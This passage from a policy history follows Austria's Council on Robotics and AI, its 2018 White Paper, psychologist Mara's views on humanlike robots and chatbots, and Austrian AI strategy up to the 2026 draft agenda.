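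The experiment used only one robot and one short meeting, and it measured what people said they would do rather than what they bought. The story also showed the Telenoid in use, so a leaflet with a good practical example might have worked just as well.

### Information, participation and persuasion

In its chapter on public information, the Council attributed much of the public's fear of robots and AI to ignorance. It argued that only specialists understand how these technologies work, and that most people know them from science fiction and from media reports with little factual content. It therefore called for serious and comprehensive information, and for clear pictures of the future that people can distinguish from science fiction.

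This is hard to reconcile with the chapter on society and law, where the Council treated public reservations as a reflection of real risks. A woman who fears that hiring software will reject her because few women have held the job before is responding to a real risk, not to films. Companies were already using AI to select applicants, and learning more about it might justifiably make her more afraid. The Telenoid experiment also complicates the Council's view of science fiction, since a science fiction story made people more comfortable with the robot.

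The Council recommended broad participation by citizens in developing the national strategy. It said the aims were to inform and educate people and to raise acceptance. As an example to follow, it named the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI. The Université de Montréal had presented draft principles for AI in November 2017 and then discussed them in workshops so the public could help shape the final version. The Council did not explain which parts of this process it wanted Austria to copy.

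None of these purposes requires the government to change its plans, so critics can object that the Council treated consultation as a form of persuasion. Suppose 200 citizens spend a weekend discussing care robots and conclude that no robot should wash or feed people in nursing homes. The weekend would be a failure if the aim was to raise acceptance, but a success if the aim was to find out how people want to live with robots.

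Other passages in the White Paper are more open, however. According to the summary, public acceptance depends on taking people's needs and fears seriously, and the chapter on information calls for letting citizens form their own view of the opportunities and risks. The principle on participation also raises questions the Council had no ready answer to, such as how to divide paid and unpaid work between people and machines and what role technology should play in care. The members wanted stakeholders involved early in a technology's development, so that it would benefit society as a whole and not just particular interests.

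This defence shows that the Council wanted more than an advertising campaign, but it does not fully answer the objection. The Council never explained what the government should do if well-informed citizens still said no. A commitment by the government to publish which of the citizens' proposals it had rejected, and why, would have helped. The Telenoid experiment shows what can go wrong when acceptance is the goal. The story and the leaflet conveyed the same basic facts, but only the story made people more willing to have the robot at home. An official who wanted to raise acceptance would therefore pick the story, even though it gave people no better grounds for deciding.

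The Council's practical proposals were more modest: bringing people into contact with robots quickly, for example through kindergarten and school visits to research laboratories, and creating an interactive website. Merely seeing a robot in person may do little to ease fears that come from films. In *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality* (2021), Mara, Stein and colleagues had 120 people watch the child-sized humanoid Roboy talk with an actor for about four and a half minutes. They randomly assigned participants to watch live, through a virtual reality headset, on a 3D screen or on an ordinary screen. The format made no significant difference to how eerie or likeable participants found Roboy, or to whether they would buy such a robot.

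With about 30 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences. The viewers only watched, whereas children program robots themselves in the school workshops that the White Paper gives as examples. The result is therefore a reason to prefer such workshops to demonstrations, but it does not show that the workshops are effective.

### Who wrote these passages

The White Paper does not attribute individual passages to anyone, and its database entry at Johannes Kepler University lists all nine council members as editors. These documents therefore do not justify crediting Mara with all of the paper's psychological content.

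Mara probably supplied at least some of the White Paper's material on how people react to robots. Its endnotes cite her article with Appel on aversion to human-like robots, and the Eurobarometer survey she liked to quote on public reservations about social robots. But the note on aversion also cites a blog hosted by Tufts University, where Scheutz works. The warning about emotional bonds and manipulation cites a 2011 chapter by Scheutz on the dangers of one-sided bonds with social robots, and does not cite Mara. Köszegi is another possible source, as she was running a doctoral programme called "Trust in Robots".

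The chapter on public information doesn't cite Mara's work. Its examples of school workshops include some run by Kugi's institute at the Vienna University of Technology and Engelhardt-Nowitzki's department at the Technikum Wien, so one or both of them probably contributed. However, we can't tell from an endnote who wrote a sentence or argued for it in a meeting, only whose work the Council used.

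### What Mara said in her own name

Mara's own views are clearer in her interviews, where her advice was often more specific than the Council's. She told VolkswagenStiftung that a robot may have a head and eyes but must remain clearly recognisable as a machine. At Ars Electronica she had seen visitors recoil from humanoid robots. For elderly care, she preferred exoskeletons that protect carers' backs and transport robots that fetch the laundry, which would leave staff more time for the residents. She did not want affectionate androids there. She assumed that people would always be better than machines at communicating and showing understanding, which fluent chatbots have since made doubtful.

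Mara thought engineers had concentrated on robots that can read people, and she wanted people to be able to read robots too. In KUKA's *The robot should be a likeable tool* (2020), an interview from 2019, she described a robot that pauses, leaving its human partner unable to tell whether it has finished or is waiting for input. In tests, people tended to break off the cooperation quickly when this happened. The problem has little to do with fear of robots, and a clearer signal from the robot might solve it where a leaflet would not.

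Mara was wary of both Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could wipe out humanity and Mark Zuckerberg's optimism about it. She thought nobody had to fear the system itself, only the people who use it and the false assumptions they build into it. She wanted less talk of terminators and more of the quality of training data. Her view fits biased hiring software well, but it is too reassuring about systems that act on their own, since an AI agent can do harm that none of its users intended. In *The demystification of the robot*, an abstract for a talk, she called for visions in which people and machines complement each other, to replace the fear of substitution. The White Paper's introduction also describes people and technology as complementary. The idea was common among researchers, so this agreement does not show who influenced whom.

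Mara also took the risk of emotional bonds seriously, though the White Paper cites Scheutz for it. In an interview with Eva Reisinger for Zeit Online, she recalled banning the voice assistant from the flat after her four-year-old daughter started asking how Alexa was. She thought it takes very little to create such a bond, since even a vacuum cleaner rolling towards someone can seem to do so on purpose. She suggested that voice assistants could sound like machines, and one of her doctoral students was studying whether people would accept such voices.

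The Council does not come up in Mara's VolkswagenStiftung interview or the one with Reisinger. Her clearest comments on its work are still those she made when she was appointed in 2017.

Her recent work has shifted from robots to chatbots. JKU, her university, lists a public talk of 21 October 2025 whose title translates as "Is anyone speaking here? Risks and side effects of simulated humanness in chatbots". A title is thin evidence, but it suggests that she still objects to machines that pass for people. An android that repels people is mainly a problem for its manufacturer, who will struggle to sell it. Chatbots pose a different problem, because seeming human may attract people and keep them talking, which gives the maker a reason to leave them that way. Some people do find such software unsettling. *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits* (Stein and MacDorman, 2024) describes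 an "uncanny valley of mind", in which machines disturb people by simulating emotion, empathy or creativity. Mara's ban on Alexa shows that she was already worried about people being drawn to humanlike machines, so her view seems to have broadened rather than reversed.

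## What became of the advice and of the Council after 2018

### From the White Paper to a national strategy

By the time the White Paper came out in November 2018, Norbert Hofer of the Freedom Party had replaced Jörg Leichtfried as technology minister. That month, the cabinet decided that Austria should have an AI strategy covering all ministries. The technology and economics ministries published a vision paper that year, *Artificial Intelligence Mission Austria 2030*, which gave the later strategy its name, AIM AT 2030.

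BMDW and BMK's cabinet paper *Strategie der Bundesregierung für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021) describes how the strategy was developed. In 2019, 160 experts from research, business, society and public administration contributed to 14 workshops. The government fell in May, before the work was finished, and the interim results went into a report that reached the cabinet in October. A coalition of the People's Party and the Greens took office in January 2020 and resumed the work that spring, building on the report. Its ministers Margarete Schramböck and Leonore Gewessler presented the strategy at Alpbach in August 2021, four years after Leichtfried had introduced the Council there, and the cabinet adopted it in September.

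The ministries described the strategy as the result of a process that began with the Council's founding in 2017, but that does not show that anyone followed the Council's advice. Their account mentions the vision paper and the experts' report of 2019, but not the White Paper. Maria Theresia Niss, a People's Party member of parliament, recalled on Politik am Ring that there had been "an expert paper" in the early phase, but did not name it. Some Council members may have attended the workshops and made their case, but the cabinet paper does not list the participants.

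### The strategy's aims and the Council's advice

The cabinet paper sets out six aims. Each has a counterpart in the White Paper:

| Aim of AIM AT 2030 | Closest advice in the White Paper |
|---|---|
| AI that serves people and the common good, respects fundamental rights, and is fair and transparent | Respect for human rights and human needs; transparency as far as technically possible |
| Red lines for high-risk AI; no machine decisions by public authorities that directly and substantially affect people | Safe technology, with people keeping responsibility |
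| A more competitive economy | Stronger industry and wider use of AI |
| Climate protection | Attention to ecological consequences |
| Internationally recognised research | Research niches that build on existing strengths |
| Worldwide standards based on European law and values | Certification, preferably at European level |

This overlap is weak evidence that the Council influenced the ministries' strategy, because both texts followed the European Union. The Council had adopted the European Commission's goals of April 2018, and the ministries wrote that their strategy drew heavily on the EU's. Any two official European texts about AI would probably have agreed on most of these points.

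The rule for public authorities is more specific than the Council's principle of human responsibility. It came when Austria's public employment service wanted to use software to calculate jobseekers' chances of finding work, and critics feared the software would discriminate against certain groups. Under the rule, software may estimate a jobseeker's chances, but an official has to decide what help the jobseeker gets. However, a hurried official may accept every estimate, in which case the jobseeker would gain little from having a human decide.

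Climate protection was a side issue for the Council but became one of the six aims of the government's strategy. This is unsurprising, since a Green minister was in charge of both climate and technology. Participation was one of the Council's five principles but is not among the six aims. In a chapter on dialogue with society, the government promised to help demystify AI. Mara had used the same word in the title of a talk, but it is too common to trace back to her. The government also promised to study information or "acceptance" campaigns abroad and use them to set goals for its own measures. It thus took up the Council's wish to raise acceptance more clearly than its wish to let citizens help shape the strategy.

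The Council's proposal for an interactive public website had a similar outcome. In an answer to parliament, Gewessler (2023) said her ministry had set aside €99,680 before tax for an information portal about the strategy, with newsletters and networking events. She said it was for people who already knew the field, such as researchers, companies and officials, and denied that it was an image campaign. The ministry would measure the website's success by the number of visits. The Council had wanted to reach people who knew robots mainly from films, but they had little reason to visit such a site.

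### The reception of the strategy

On 18 October 2021, the moderator of Politik am Ring read out a joint statement in which several research institutions called the strategy "a bitter disappointment" and a danger to Austria as a location for research and business. Clemens Wasner of AI Austria, an independent think tank, said on the programme that Austria had a declaration of intent rather than a strategy, while Germany, Italy and Slovenia had already set aside hundreds of millions of euros.

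Köszegi, the Council's chair, was a guest on the same programme. She said the strategy had come very late, leaving Austria last in Europe, and blamed two changes of government and an interim cabinet of experts. "Last" was a slight exaggeration. Austria's Court of Audit (Rechnungshof) later examined the timing in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025). The European Commission had asked member states for a strategy by mid-2019. By May 2021, 20 of them had one and Austria was among the seven that did not, but four of the other six still had none in February 2022.

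She also criticised the content, which she said lacked priorities, such as a decision on which existing research centres to strengthen, and concrete measures, for example for a secure data infrastructure. She complained that nobody was discussing the transition in working life. According to serious studies, she said, automation would replace 10 to 15% of jobs, but digitalisation and automation would affect almost 90%, so people would need far more retraining than schools and public institutions could provide alone. Retraining had been the Council's most urgent advice on work three years earlier. Its chair was still arguing for it in 2021, which suggests that she did not think the government had acted on the advice.

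Niss replied for the People's Party that two changes of government and then the pandemic had delayed the work, which she called a stupid chain of events. She said the strategy set a framework and was "agile", meaning that the government would fill in the details later. She also rejected the charge that there was no money, saying the state was spending €160 million on applied AI research that year. Süleyman Zorba, the Greens' spokesman, accepted much of the criticism. He said that Austria had missed opportunities, but that funding for AI came from many programmes without "AI" in their names.

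They were right that there was money. The Court of Audit found that the technology ministry had supported research projects closely related to AI with about €422 million between 2021 and 2023, roughly €140 million a year. But the strategy did not steer this spending. It listed 64 measures, plus 27 for particular sectors, with no budget and no indication of which ministry was responsible for each. Many measures committed the government only to "examine" or "push forward" something. When ministries reported their progress in 2022, Gewessler's list contained 20 measures with at least one completed activity, though a single activity could be a small part of a measure.

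In November 2024 the ministries published an implementation plan with 47 measures. The Rechnungshof welcomed it but found that it lacked costs, timetables and measurable indicators, and judged that generative AI had already made the 2021 strategy outdated. The White Paper had the same gaps, although omitting a budget is more excusable for an advisory body than for a government.

### How the Council ended

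The Council probably ended when its members' terms ran out in late 2021. Die Macher reported in 2017 that Mara's appointment was for four years. The Council first met in its official form on 24 October 2017, and Köszegi appeared on television as its chair six days before the four years from that date were over. The *policy advising* page of Mark Coeckelbergh's website dates his membership from 2017 to 2021.

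The cabinet paper of September 2021 assigned the strategy's implementation to a working group of ministries and gave the Council no role. The group was to stay in close contact with experts from research, business and civil society.

Later documents fit this explanation without proving it. Gewessler's answer of April 2023 does not mention the Council, but the members of parliament had asked her about measures and a campaign, not about advisers. The Court of Audit's list of seven important national bodies and institutions concerned with AI is stronger evidence. It includes a small association of researchers and an online marketplace, but not the Council. The auditors would probably have included a government advisory council if it had still been meeting in 2024.

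Forum Alpbach's undated profile *Sabine Theresia Koeszegi* suggests otherwise, listing her as chair "since 2017", but organisers often leave such profiles unchanged for years.

No formal decision to close the Council or official reason for closing it has come to light, so it would be wrong to say that a minister dissolved it. A minister could end the Council by not appointing anyone when the terms expired, and would not have had to explain this in public.

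The date Mara's membership ended is not documented. According to an online profile published with Reisinger's interview, she "was active for many years" in the Council. The profile mentions a prize she won in 2021, so it was written or updated that year or later. "Many years" would fit a full four-year term, but she could also have left early.

### The AI Advisory Board and Mara's later posts

Austria set up a new expert body in February 2024, the AI Advisory Board (Beirat für Künstliche Intelligenz). It follows technical developments, contributes to the national strategy, and advises the federal government and RTR, the company that regulates broadcasting and telecommunications. Unlike the Council, it has a legal basis, so a minister cannot let it lapse as quietly.

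*Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the government website Digital Austria, lists eleven members, of whom only Köszegi had served on the nine-member Council. Mara is not on the list. The law asks for members with special knowledge of ethics, research, economics, law or technology. A psychologist could qualify as a researcher, but the law did not require the government to appoint one. The Chamber of Labour, which had its own expert on the Council, is not represented either. Instead, the government created a separate forum for associations and interest groups, and 23 of them attended its first meeting in March 2024. The experts can now finish their advice without having to convince employee representatives, whereas on the Council a trade unionist, an engineer and a psychologist had to agree on one text.

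Mara got another position close to government. The profile published with Reisinger's interview lists her as a member of the supervisory board of the Austrian Research Promotion Agency (FFG), which handled the €422 million for AI-related research. A supervisory board usually oversees management and does not choose projects, so her membership does not mean she decided who received the money. The post also does not continue her work on the Council, since the FFG funds research in every field of technology.

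In 2024, the Advisory Board and the Austrian Council for Sciences, Innovation, and Technology (FORWIT) issued a joint appeal to the next government, FORWIT's *AI*, which proposed seven measures. The first was to revise the AI strategy in light of new technology and draw up a concrete plan to implement it. They also wanted a separate state secretariat for digitalisation, an independent centre of expertise on AI and better conditions for international AI companies. The last measure was to strengthen public trust and discuss opportunities and risks in a balanced way. Horst Bischof, the Advisory Board's chairman, thought people needed technical understanding for this and, like the Council in 2018, expected knowledge to create trust.

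### Certification and oversight under the EU AI Act

The Council had wanted certification at European level, and policy came closest to its advice on this point. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets stricter rules for riskier systems and bans some uses. High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the legal requirements.

The Council did not say who should do the checking. Under the Act, providers mostly do it themselves. According to the Rechnungshof, outside bodies check compliance only in limited cases involving biometric systems, such as face recognition. A company that sells software for sorting job applications can therefore assess its own product. This makes the national market surveillance authorities more important, because they monitor high-risk systems and receive reports of serious incidents. The Council had also recommended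 regulatory sandboxes, where companies can develop and test AI, and the Act requires each country to set one up.

Two members of the Austrian Council, Köszegi and Coeckelbergh, also sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019. Mara had hoped in 2017 that the Council would contribute at European level. It may have done so through these two members, but they were only a small part of a large group, and the Council cannot take credit for an EU law.

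Article 50 of the Act requires companies to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The consultant Januschewsky (2026) reminded Austrian businesses in *KI-Strategie Österreich* that the rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Mara had made a similar demand in 2017, that people should recognise a machine at once, but she wanted the design to make this clear, for example through a voice that sounds like a machine. A company can comply with Article 50 by showing a notice at the start of a chat, but a user may read it and still grow attached to the chatbot.

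Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, but according to Januschewsky, Austria still had no market surveillance authority in November 2026. A rejected applicant who suspects that a hiring program breaks the Act therefore does not know where to complain. In the same month, the human rights organisation SOS Mitmensch publicly asked the government where people should report violations.

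### A new strategy in 2026

On 14 September 2026, Chancellor Christian Stocker asked state secretary Alexander Pröll to write a new strategy to replace AIM AT 2030, whose cabinet paper was dated exactly five years earlier. The Greens (Grüne, 2026) complained that the announcement included no timetable, details or budget. Their spokesman, Süleyman Zorba, had defended the 2021 strategy against much the same criticism when his party was in government.

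FORWIT's working group on AI made its own proposals in October. FORWIT's *AI Agenda Austria* (2026) recommended that Austria present itself as a "Trusted AI Jurisdiction". Köszegi had made a similar argument in 2021, saying that consumers would pay more for AI that met high ethical standards. However, Austria will find it hard to promote itself as trustworthy as long as it has no authority to enforce the rules.

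Pröll presented his agenda on 19 November under the title "KIpppunkt", a pun on the German words for AI and tipping point. The text, the Bundeskanzleramt's *KI-Agenda* (2026), is a discussion draft with 15 fields of action, and the finished strategy is due in the first half of 2027. Robots are prominent again in the draft. Pröll wants a national "mission" for physical AI, meaning AI in machines, vehicles and factories, and would rather build on Austria's industrial strengths than copy Silicon Valley. The Council gave similar advice in 2018.

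One of the 15 fields is about keeping people as the measure of technology, and Pröll wants the constitution to state that technological progress must serve people. The wording and legal effect are still open. The Council's principle that people should not have to adapt to machines in degrading ways was narrower but easier to apply, because a worker can more easily show that a robot's pace degrades her than that progress has failed to serve people in general.

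Citizens can comment on the agenda online by rating proposals and adding their own. In his invitation, published in APA-OTS's *KIPPPUNKT* (2026), Pröll asked people where the government should be bolder and which opportunities it was still missing, but not what it should leave alone. The digital rights group epicenter.works' *Österreichs KI-Strategie* (2026) nevertheless demanded independent oversight, clear limits on AI surveillance, and a right to have one's case handled without AI, with a human making the final decision. The government had already promised in its 2021 strategy that people and not machines would make important administrative decisions, but that promise gave nobody an enforceable right.
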